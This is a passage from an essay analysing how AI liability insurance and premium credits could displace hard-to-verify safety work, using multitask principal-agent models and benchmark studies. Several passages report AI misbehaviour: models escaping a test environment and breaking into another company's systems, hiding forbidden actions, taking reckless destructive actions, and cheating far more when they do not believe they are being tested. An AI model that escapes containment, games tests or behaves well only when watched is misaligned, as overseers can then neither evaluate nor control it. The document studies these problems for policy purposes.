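| Researchers learn to prevent a rare fault that the tests don't cover | $1,500,000 | $0 |

Critics of premium credits worry about the case in the bottom row, where the company has made its agent safer but none of the numbers in the formula has changed. The company would still save the $750,000 in the first row if it had trained the agent to do well on the tests and changed little else.

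A delayed launch lowers the premium because the company uses the agent less. The insurer can reward this caution without finding out why the company waited. But it would reward a delay caused by a software bug just as much, and it would give no discount to a company that left out a dangerous feature if customers used the product as often as before. In most cases, a company that delayed a launch would also lose far more in sales than it saved in premiums.

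Trout and colleagues propose the formula mainly for companies that build or use agents on top of frontier models. They also want insurers to look beyond scores. They think some of the most useful information is what the people responsible for AI risk understand, what powers they have, and what their track record is. Underwriters would also ask for incident logs and records of how often human supervisors override an agent. A good underwriter could use the answers to tell apart companies with similar test results.

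But the same paper recommends that insurers reward the adoption of "any robust standard" for agents, and suggests a composite safety score like the one US property insurers use to grade local fire services. A company seeking a lower premium would then have a reason to look for the cheapest points. The paper defends scoring by citing building codes, which insurers also grade, and a finding that updated codes bring $11 in benefits for each dollar of cost. Builders and insurers have long studied fires, but nobody has comparable evidence about which AI controls prevent losses.

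### Symbolic safeguards

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurance, because insurers will have little data on many AI risks, few technical experts and no agreed list of effective safeguards. They think insurers may reduce their customers' liability without reducing harm, for example by requiring "symbolic safeguards" that look good in court or to a regulator but leave the AI system no safer. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may happen often enough for insurers to learn from them.

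A symbolic safeguard is a form of gaming because it improves a company's record without improving safety as much. A policy document that takes a lawyer a week to write diverts little work from research. A symbolic safeguard could do more damage if it required hundreds of hours of testing by people who would otherwise investigate strange model behaviour. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents than rely on liability and insurers to make AI safer.

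Connecticut has created a pilot programme, due to start in July 2027, in which licensed organisations will verify AI systems and their findings will count as evidence in civil lawsuits. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to give credit for such verification. A developer could then use one certificate to get both a lower premium and a stronger defence in court.

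The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, warns that a certificate can do harm when it shields a company from liability. A developer that faces liability has a reason to reduce risk by any method worth its cost, but one with a shield has a reason to do only what earns the certificate. The argument against premium credits is similar, but a full shield would do more damage than a partial credit because it would remove the liability that rewards other safety work.

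### A surcharge for opacity

Weil wants the law to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. He argues that an insurer will lose money on claims if it underestimates a developer's risk, and lose the customer if it overestimates it. He would base premiums on the amount of computation used to train a model, its capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys it. The insurer would charge more where the risk remained unclear, and he calls this extra charge a "tax on opacity and misalignment".

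Such a surcharge could reward hard-to-verify work if the developer found a way to show its value. Suppose the insurer adds a $500,000 surcharge for uncertainty to the premium of Alder, the invented careful developer that pays $2 million because its file looks the same as its careless rival's. If an outside examination could show that Alder is careful, its premium would fall from $2.5 million to its expected loss of $1 million, so Alder would gain by paying up to $1.5 million for the examination. If no examination could show this, Alder would pay the surcharge however careful it was, and would have a reason to switch to safety work that an insurer could understand.

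The surcharge for uncertainty might encourage interpretability research. A method that explained a model's behaviour well enough to make evaluations more reliable could reduce the insurer's uncertainty and therefore the price. But the insurer would first have to accept the method, and a policy renewed every year would give little incentive to a developer that expected acceptance to take ten years.

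Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs trillions of dollars, so it has no financial reason to price that part of the risk. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep government oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

Weil also argues that much of the work that prevents insurable losses prevents catastrophes as well. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident exposed weakened safeguards and poor containment, and he expects the worst scenarios to involve the same failures. He says security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring would help with both kinds of harm.

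Insurers can check all three of those measures fairly well. If the measures also account for most of what prevents catastrophes, premiums that favour them do little harm, even when they draw effort away from other safety work. But if the worst outcomes depend on faults that containment and monitoring miss, such as a model behaving well only while it is being watched, a developer could earn every discount on Weil's list and still neglect the research that matters most for preventing those outcomes.

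### How much the market's design matters

Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurance won't work well as a form of regulation without help from public policy, but he thinks they draw too pessimistic a lesson from cyber insurance. He points out that attackers constantly adapt to new cyber defences, while many AI failures involve no attacker. Insurers can also test a live AI system cheaply, which they could never do with a nuclear accident.

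Trout expects much to depend on who the insurers are and how they compete. If many insurers compete for the same customers, each has a reason to keep its assessments short and its prices low. In his earlier article, he favours a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own, but he doubts that one will form without government intervention. Weil also wants governments to give insurers a larger role. He co-wrote the AIUC-led report, although according to the report its listed authors don't necessarily endorse all its claims.

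The small number of frontier developers gives Trout's view some support. A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers can't send an engineer to each, and Trout and colleagues note that automated scans have mainly helped insurers serve small and medium-sized companies. Large companies with complicated risks still get more personal attention. An insurer with five frontier developers as customers could afford to study each one closely, as nuclear insurers do with power plants. But losing any of the five would be costly, so a developer that disliked the scrutiny could threaten to switch insurers. A sole insurer would face less of this pressure, though a large developer could still set up its own captive insurer unless the law prevented it.

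## The multitask model applied to insurance premiums

An insurer will see some of a developer's safety work better than the rest, however closely it looks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard economic analysis of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a principal offers rewards to an agent, who decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Here the insurer is the principal and the developer is the agent.

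### Several tasks and one measure

Their main example is a teacher. A school wants her to teach basic skills, encourage curiosity and help pupils write and speak well. Standardised tests measure only the basic skills. In older models the agent had a single task, so a bigger reward produced more work. In their model, a bonus for test scores also changes how the teacher divides her attention, and she may cut back on everything the tests don't measure.

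How far she cuts back depends on how doing one task affects the effort the other takes. The tasks are substitutes if doing more of one makes the other harder for her, for example because both take up the same afternoon. They are complements if doing more of one makes the other easier, as when she learns from marking essays which pupils can't spell.

Suppose the school pays α for each unit of measured performance in basic skills and can't measure anything else. As long as the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching, the best α is:

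α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is what the school gains from a little more work on basic skills, and B₂ is what it gains from a little more of the other teaching. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder each task gets as she does more of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much other teaching she gives up for each extra unit of work on basic skills. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra basic-skills teaching minus the value of the teaching it displaces. In the denominator, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the random error in the test. Raising either one makes the best reward smaller but cannot turn it from positive to negative.

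An extra hour on basic skills might be worth $10 to the school, and an extra hour on the rest $30. If each hour gained on basic skills takes half an hour from the rest, the top line is $10 − $15 = −$5. The negative result means that the school should in principle penalise high scores, but the teacher could avoid the penalty by letting her pupils do badly, so the best the school can do is pay nothing for scores. An insurer that charged extra for published evaluations would have the same problem, because developers would stop publishing them.

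### Why a flat fee can be best

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily tell whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail. The builder has a certain amount of effort to give and doesn't mind how he divides it. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads him to put all his effort into speed. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the best contract is a flat fee.

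They use this result to explain why home improvement contracts rarely include penalties for delay, although such penalties are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. They admit there is another explanation: homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a deadline meaningless.

The argument for weak rewards needs some motive besides the reward to keep the unmeasured work going. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a certain point, and that within that limit they will divide their effort as the customer asks. If that were false, a homeowner who paid the builder a flat fee would get nothing.

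Ownership can provide that motive. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Unlike a manager, a franchisee who neglects the restaurant to increase this month's sales damages her own property. Insurance moves a developer towards the manager's position, because the insurer bears part of the loss if the developer neglects safety.

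Some AI researchers have used the same theory for a different purpose. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats an AI system as the agent, which shifts its effort towards whatever its evaluators measure. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a conclusion closer to the critics' worry about premium credits. In its model, one company builds a general AI system and others adapt it for particular fields. A weak safety standard that applies only to the companies adapting the system can make the final products less safe than having no standard. However, the model concerns interdependent companies, whereas the argument about premium credits concerns two tasks inside one company.

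### A developer with two kinds of safety work

The insurance model below is a new and deliberately simple one. Nobody has fitted it to data, and its numbers are invented.

A developer chooses an amount *a* of documentable work, such as published evaluations, and an amount *h* of hard-to-verify work, such as interpretability research. Each unit of *a* lowers expected harm by *p*, and each unit of *h* lowers it by *q*. The developer bears a retained share *s* of the harm. Each unit of *a* also earns the developer *m* from customers and legal requirements, and *b* as a premium credit.

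The work costs (a² + h²)/2 + gah, where *g* lies between −1 and 1. Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of either kind of work costs more than the one before. The two kinds are substitutes if *g* is positive, meaning that doing more of one raises the cost of each extra unit of the other, and complements if *g* is negative.

The developer wants to make this as large as possible:

s(pa + qh) + (m + b)a − (a² + h²)/2 − gah

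It does more of each kind of work until the last unit only just pays for itself. In the two conditions below, the left side is the cost of that last unit and the right side is what the developer earns from it:

a + gh = sp + m + b

h + ga = sq

Solving them together gives:

a = (sp + m + b − gsq)/(1 − g²)

h = (sq − g(sp + m + b))/(1 − g²)

When the credit *b* rises by one unit, *a* rises by 1/(1 − g²) and *h* falls by g/(1 − g²). The total harm prevented, pa + qh, therefore changes by (p − gq)/(1 − g²).

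So a credit reduces hard-to-verify work whenever *g* is positive, but it increases harm only if *gq* is greater than *p*. The expression *p − gq* is the value of the extra documentable work minus the value of the work it displaces, which is the numerator of the teacher formula in different notation. The equations apply only while the developer does some of both kinds of work, since it can't do a negative amount of either.

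### The same credit at three developers

Let p = 1 and q = 3, so a unit of hard-to-verify work prevents three times as much harm as a unit of documentable work. The developer bears a fifth of the harm (s = 0.2) and earns m = 0.5 from customers and the law. The table shows the effect of raising the credit from 0 to 0.2.

| How the two kinds of work interact | Documentable work | Hard-to-verify work | Harm prevented |
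|---|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes (g = 0.5) | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 1.53 → 1.40 |
| Weak substitutes (g = 0.2) | 0.60 → 0.81 | 0.48 → 0.44 | 2.04 → 2.13 |
| Complements (g = −0.5) | 1.33 → 1.60 | 1.27 → 1.40 | 5.13 → 5.80 |

The totals differ between rows mainly because safety work is cheaper when *g* is lower, so the changes within each row matter more.

In the top row, the developer drops 40% of its hard-to-verify work but prevents only 9% less harm, because the extra evaluations also prevent some harm. In the middle row, it drops 9% of its hard-to-verify work and harm goes down. The threshold between an increase and a decrease in harm is g = 1/3.

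A careful insurer would set a different credit for each case. Suppose it bears the 80% of the harm that the developer doesn't. If it ignores the work that evaluations displace, it will think each unit of evaluations saves it 0.8. If it accounts for that work, the saving is 0.8 × (1 − 3g), which is 0.32 in the middle row and 2.00 in the bottom row. In the top row it is −0.40, so the insurer loses money on every extra unit of evaluations it encourages.

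A larger credit isn't always worse. The most damaging credit is the one just large enough to eliminate hard-to-verify work. In the top row, that credit is 0.5, and the harm prevented falls to 1.20. Raising the credit further only adds evaluations, so the harm prevented increases again. It reaches 1.50 at a credit of 0.8, and above about 0.83 it exceeds the 1.53 that the developer prevented without any credit.

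### What the developer would do without outside rewards

The credit can't increase harm in this model if the developer already does some documentable work purely to reduce its own losses. When *m* and *b* are both zero, the formula for *a* becomes s(p − gq)/(1 − g²), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *gq*. That is also the condition for a credit to reduce harm. A developer whose only reason to run evaluations is that it bears part of the harm won't run any if they displace more valuable work.

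With strong substitutes and m = 0, the developer does no evaluations. It does 0.6 units of hard-to-verify work and prevents 1.80 of harm. When customers and the law reward evaluations at m = 0.5, the harm prevented falls to 1.53, and the premium credit lowers it further to 1.40. The rewards from customers and the law therefore reduce the harm prevented by about twice as much as the credit does. An objection to premium credits on these grounds also applies to other rewards for the same documents.

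But customers might reward safety itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build on an AI model and pay more for a safer one because they bear costs when it is unsafe. The developer invests in safety so that it can charge them more. If customers learn how safe a model is by using it, a hidden improvement that prevents failures earns the developer money just as a visible one does. Like a larger retained share, this encourages both kinds of work. If customers only ask to see a certificate, as many buyers of AI agents seem to, the extra they pay should be counted in *m*.

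### Cover can do more damage than the credit

Suppose the strong-substitutes developer gets no credit but buys more insurance, so that its retained share falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Its hard-to-verify work falls from 0.33 to zero, and its documentable work rises from 0.53 to 0.60 because the two no longer compete. The harm prevented drops from 1.53 to 0.60, a loss of 0.93, which is seven times the loss of 0.13 that the credit caused.

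This developer runs more evaluations than before and does no interpretability research, even though the insurer never offered a premium credit. How much hard-to-verify work the developer does depends on its share of the harm, and customers pay for evaluations whether or not it has insurance. An investigator who visited the developer might well blame a premium credit by mistake.

A credit of 0.2 would now raise the harm prevented from 0.60 to 0.80, just as a credit helped in the earlier example with full cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar argument by the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, who favoured a government subsidy for home fire extinguishers because people with fire insurance take too few precautions.

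But insurance doesn't always reduce the retained share. A developer with $10 billion in assets that caused $40 billion of harm would lose everything even with a $10 billion policy, because it would still owe $30 billion. The policy therefore hardly changes its incentive to prevent a loss of that size. The same policy would cover a $5 billion liability in full, removing the developer's incentive to prevent it. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million would make little difference in either case.

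*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that developers should have to buy insurance against catastrophes, partly because they couldn't pay for the damage themselves. It also suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. In the model, a developer that believes the harm is half its true size acts as if its retained share were half as large. An insurer with a better estimate could correct this for evaluations by offering a larger credit, but it couldn't use a credit to correct the developer's neglect of interpretability.

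According to the same paper, insurers can sometimes prevent more harm than liability would alone, even though their usual tools "mitigate but don't eliminate moral hazard". Parra and Winter point out that, in theory, full liability insurance could leave matters worse than if the company went bankrupt after a large loss, but they suspect this effect isn't important in practice.

### A fixed safety budget

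So far, the developer could expand its evaluations without cutting anything else if it was willing to pay the rising cost. Many managers instead give a safety department a fixed number of staff for the year. Each extra unit of evaluations then takes a whole unit away from interpretability, so a credit increases harm whenever *q* exceeds *p*, even if *g* is small.

The developer in the middle row of the table, with weak substitutes, did about 1.08 units of safety work in total before the credit. If its managers hold that total fixed, it moves effort between the two kinds until moving any more would gain it nothing. This gives:

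a − h = (sp + m + b − sq)/(1 − g)

A credit of 0.2 then shifts 0.125 units from hard-to-verify work to documentable work. The harm prevented falls from 2.04 to 1.79, whereas with a flexible budget it rose to 2.13. So the same credit at the same developer can decrease or increase the harm prevented, depending on whether the safety department can hire.

A fixed budget is probably realistic for a few months, since experienced researchers are scarce and take time to recruit. Over several years, a rich developer could employ more of them. The credit brings in money, but the company can spend it on something other than safety.

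Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak rewards. They warn that this isn't always possible, because one factory worker can't produce the quantity while another supplies the quality. Evaluations and interpretability are easier to separate. With two teams, an interpretability researcher has no personal reason to switch to evaluations. But a premium credit could still influence whoever decides how many people each team may hire.

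### Do evaluations and interpretability compete?

Nobody appears to have measured *g* at an AI developer. The only evidence is a handful of accounts from research teams, and they conflict.

The best example of complements comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, which Nanda (2025) describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model appeared perfectly aligned, but only because it had recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on prompts that described a real user. When they subtracted the difference, the model no longer seemed to treat the situation as a test, and the evaluations became informative again. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, admires the work but had no part in it.

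He also thinks the method worked because it was crude, and that the field's more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models contributed nothing to this result. A developer that wanted better evaluations would therefore have had a reason to fund the simple method, but not the long-term research that critics of premium credits most fear will be neglected.

*Pando* (2026) tests more systematically whether looking inside a model helps to predict what it will do. Its researchers trained 720 models to make decisions by simple hidden rules. They then gave an investigator ten examples of each model's behaviour, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and asked it to predict further decisions. When the models explained their decisions honestly, questioning them worked at least as well as any of the tools. Looking inside helped only when the tool singled out the features that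 drove the decision, which most tools failed to do. The models were artificial and followed far simpler rules than a frontier model does, but the result is a reason not to assume that interpretability research generally improves evaluations.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand fully how neural networks work. The team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding out why they misbehaved. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading what the models write. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to investigate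 these incidents.

The team's change of direction is evidence for both sides. Its methods are useful for monitoring and investigations, which suggests that research complements that work. But researchers who investigate incidents have less time for long-term research, so the two compete for staff. None of the reasons Lindsey gives involve insurance, and the team may well be preventing more harm than before. Still, the episode shows how a premium credit for monitoring might affect such a team.

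Some interpretability research also appears in documents that an insurer can read. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were wrong. A credit for thorough system cards could pay for more analyses like this one. The developer might then do less long-term interpretability research, even though the insurer would see more interpretability work than before.

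Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, once had separate teams for evaluations and interpretability. According to its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo wanted safety assessments to require tests that look inside a model, and its interpretability team was trying to detect deception with such tests. The early results weren't reliable enough to use alone. Both teams depended on the same limited funding, and the organisation's leaders spent so much time raising money that their technical work suffered.

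*Apollo update May 2026* (2026) summarises Apollo's priorities, covering research on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals), monitoring and governance, but does not mention an interpretability team. This is weak evidence that evaluations crowded out interpretability, because a team can disappear for many reasons. A small organisation that depends on donations may also have to make choices that a frontier developer can avoid.

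Evaluations probably complement simple interpretability methods that developers can use now, but compete with long-term research for the same people. How much it matters if that research is neglected depends on how much harm it would have prevented. Nanda's team spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. He says he learned little until the team began testing whether the technique helped with particular tasks. If he is right, some of the research that a credit might displace is worth less than its supporters think.

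Interpretability can also improve evaluations without reducing the work they take. The method Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5 made the results more trustworthy, but publishing the perfect score would have been less work. This links the benefits of the two tasks rather than their costs, and such a link doesn't enter Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward because the agent doesn't share in the benefits. A developer does, but only through its retained share, so if that is 20%, it takes account of a fifth of the harm that better evaluations would prevent.

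The insurer can partly change this by choosing what to reward. If it gives the credit for any published evaluation, interpretability doesn't help the developer earn it. If it gives the credit only when the developer has checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested, the developer needs someone who can look inside the model, and evaluation and interpretability become complements.

### Risk and the reasons for buying insurance

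The insurance model assumes that the developer cares only about its average gains and losses. Holmstrom and Milgrom include a dislike of risk, but they say that their results don't depend on it. In their formula, disliking risk makes the best reward smaller but doesn't change whether there should be one. If a safe model can score badly on an evaluation by chance, a developer that dislikes risk won't want its premium to depend heavily on the score, so the insurer should offer a smaller credit for a good score.

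They note that the random error in their formula could also stand for manipulation. If a developer can spend money on improving its scores without improving its model, a larger credit will produce more real work but also more of this waste. The best credit is therefore again smaller than it would otherwise be, even if the developer takes no effort away from interpretability.

A large company may have no reason to dislike risk, since its shareholders can spread their money across many companies. Parra and Winter suggest that companies may buy insurance mainly for the insurer's expertise. Fire insurers, for instance, know more about preventing fires than most of their customers do. An AI insurer with similar expertise could help a developer do hard-to-verify safety work better, whatever premium it charged. At present, though, frontier developers probably know much more about AI safety than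 their insurers do.

### Staff who care about safety

Many people who work on AI safety would do some of that work without a financial incentive. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that criticism of AI companies has worked surprisingly well, partly because many of their employees want to do the right thing. He is urging people to criticise the companies more, so he has a reason to emphasise past successes, but his claim about the employees is plausible.

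To include this in the model, suppose the developer values each unit of hard-to-verify work at 0.3 for its own sake. With strong substitutes, a retained share of 0.1 and no credit, it now does 0.4 units of that work instead of none. The harm prevented rises from 0.60 to 1.60, slightly more than with a retained share of 0.2 and no such motive.

A credit of 0.2 now lowers the developer's hard-to-verify work from 0.40 to 0.27 and the harm it prevents from 1.60 to 1.47, whereas the same credit was beneficial without the motive. Premium credits are therefore more likely to do damage at conscientious developers than at careless ones, which have little hard-to-verify work to cut.

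A conscientious developer might refuse to let its interpretability team shrink, whatever the insurer pays for, in which case the credit would not displace the team's work. Staff can also discourage neglect. Wiblin says that companies fear losing employees who come to see them as the villains, and then struggling to hire good replacements. Employees can often tell whether their company takes interpretability seriously, even when an insurer can't. If enough of them would leave over it, the company has a financial reason to keep doing work that never affects its premium.

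## How well measured AI safety reflects actual safety

In the model of premium credits, each unit of documentable work prevents a known amount of harm. A real insurer sees only a score, certificate or report, and has to estimate how much harm the work behind it prevents.

### Noise, distortion and gaming

Noise is random error. If a developer runs the same test twice on the same model and gets 82% and then 88%, the insurer learns nothing from the difference. Distortion is the mismatch between what a reward encourages and what would reduce harm most. A developer that earns a discount for preventing offensive language will work on that, even if faulty code costs its customers far more. Gaming means improving the rewarded measure without a matching improvement in safety, for example by training a model on the test questions.

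An insurer can reduce noise by repeating a test and averaging the results, but this doesn't reduce distortion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should cover. The number of evaluations a developer publishes is an extreme case, because everyone who counts them gets the same total, but that total is a poor measure of safety.

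Claims records are close to what the insurer cares about, at least for harm below the policy limit. But when large losses are rare, most of the difference between two developers' records is luck. An insurer that relies on feature rating because it has too few claims accepts more distortion in return for less noise.

### Measuring distortion as an angle

In 1994 the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie analysed how a performance measure that doesn't match an employer's interests directs effort to the wrong tasks. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a measure by two numbers, the cosine of an angle for distortion and another number for risk, which comes from noise.

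In the earlier example, a unit of documentable work prevents 1 unit of harm and a unit of hard-to-verify work prevents 3. Draw an arrow from the origin of a graph to the point (1, 3). Then draw a second arrow to show what the insurer rewards. If it pays only for documentable work, this arrow goes to (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To calculate it, multiply the matching coordinates, add the results, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

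(1 × 1 + 3 × 0) ÷ (√10 × 1) = 0.32

Now suppose the insurer finds a rough way to assess hard-to-verify work and gives it half the weight of documentable work. The second arrow goes to (1, 0.5):

(1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ (√10 × √1.25) = 0.71

A larger credit makes the second arrow longer but doesn't turn it, so it leaves the distortion unchanged.

The table shows what these figures mean in the simplest case, where neither kind of work affects the cost of the other, the measure has no noise, and the developer is motivated only by the reward. In each row, the insurer chooses the reward size that does the most good.

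| Reward weights | Cosine | Documentable work | Hard-to-verify work | Harm prevented | Cost of the work | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1.00 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.71 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.32 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The net benefit is proportional to the square of the cosine. Rewarding only documentable work produces a tenth of the net benefit of a perfect reward, and adding the rough assessment of the other work raises this to half.

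*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* extends the simple cosine to other cost functions and shows that the simple version is unreliable when one kind of work makes the other harder or easier. If the developer does some of both kinds of work, the adjusted figure for rewarding documentable work alone is 0.69 with the complements from the earlier example, but −0.19 with the strong substitutes, where the reward does harm.

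No insurer can calculate how closely measured AI safety reflects actual safety, because nobody knows how much harm each kind of safety work prevents. If a unit of interpretability research prevented only as much harm as a unit of evaluations, rewarding evaluations alone would score 0.71 on cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. People who disagree about premium credits may really be disagreeing about the relative amounts of harm that different kinds of safety work prevent.

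### When a good predictor stops predicting

An insurer might not avoid these problems by rewarding whatever has been associated with low losses in the past, because under Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

In a hypothetical market of 100 developers, half are as careful as Alder, with a 1% chance each year of a $100 million liability, and half are as careless as Birch, with a 3% chance. Before any insurer offers a credit, 40 of the careful developers and 10 of the careless ones publish their evaluations. The developers that publish therefore have an average 1.4% chance of the liability each year, and the rest have an average 2.6% chance.

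An insurer with excellent data notices this and charges publishers $1.4 million for full cover and everyone else $2.6 million. Publishing costs much less than the $1.2 million it now saves, so all 100 developers publish. The average chance of a loss among publishers rises to 2%, although no developer has become safer or more dangerous, and the insurer loses $600,000 a year on each policy. Publication no longer shows which developers are careful.

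Some of the relationship between published evaluations and losses would survive if the evaluations themselves prevented losses, or if good evaluations were much more expensive for careless developers to produce than for careful ones. Past data can't show the insurer which of these is true, because it comes from a time when nobody was paid to publish evaluations.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

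In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. They collected language models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's scores into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale on which the models differ most. Among the 26 chat models, this scale accounted for about 70% of the variation in scores.

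Finally, they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
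| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | People would prefer its answers | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply agree with the user | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

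For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. They call it "safetywashing" to present capability gains as safety gains.

A premium credit for a high TruthfulQA score would mostly go to developers with the most capable models, which they would have built anyway. Those models would also tend to contain more information about biological weapons.

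A benchmark score that follows capability could still predict an insurer's losses quite well if more capable models make fewer mistakes and so cause fewer claims. The score would then be a fair basis for a premium but a weak incentive for safety, because the developer could earn the discount without doing extra safety work. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

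### Benchmarks that disagree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often did not. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias, some pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

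Benchmarks that used an AI model to grade free-form answers tended to agree with each other whatever they were supposed to measure, so the scoring method sometimes mattered more than the subject. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things. But an insurer that gave a credit for "a good bias score" would let the developer choose the test, and a different test could rank models differently.

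BBQ, a set of questions about social situations, is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. For example, a model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then have to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

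AI agents are even harder to compare. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that labels every record "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.69, because it catches all the unsafe records and 52.7% of the records are in fact unsafe. Five of the 21 models tested on R-Judge scored lower, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

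AgentHarm, another of the four, tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks. On R-Judge it correctly labelled only 4% of harmless records, the lowest share of the 18. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it was weak, since a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe behaviour.

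Wang and colleagues also show that correlations between safety benchmarks can be misleading when few models are tested. R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to conflict when seven models were compared, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. An insurer that covers five frontier developers would be looking for patterns in an even smaller group.

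Most safety benchmarks are also far simpler than the situations in which agents cause losses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed test a single exchange with a model. An agent may damage a customer's files partway through a task that lasts hours.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its alignment tests in 2025, and the problem appears to be growing. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about the test itself as capabilities training continued. In Anthropic's assessment, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

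A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. To find out whether recognition matters, Anthropic suppressed it in Claude Opus 4.6, using much the same method as on Sonnet 4.5. According to the system card, which Ivanov quotes in a forum post, the model then misbehaved moderately more often. Apollo Research also tested the model, but didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. An insurer that gave a credit simply for commissioning an outside evaluation would still have given the full credit for Apollo's.

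In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

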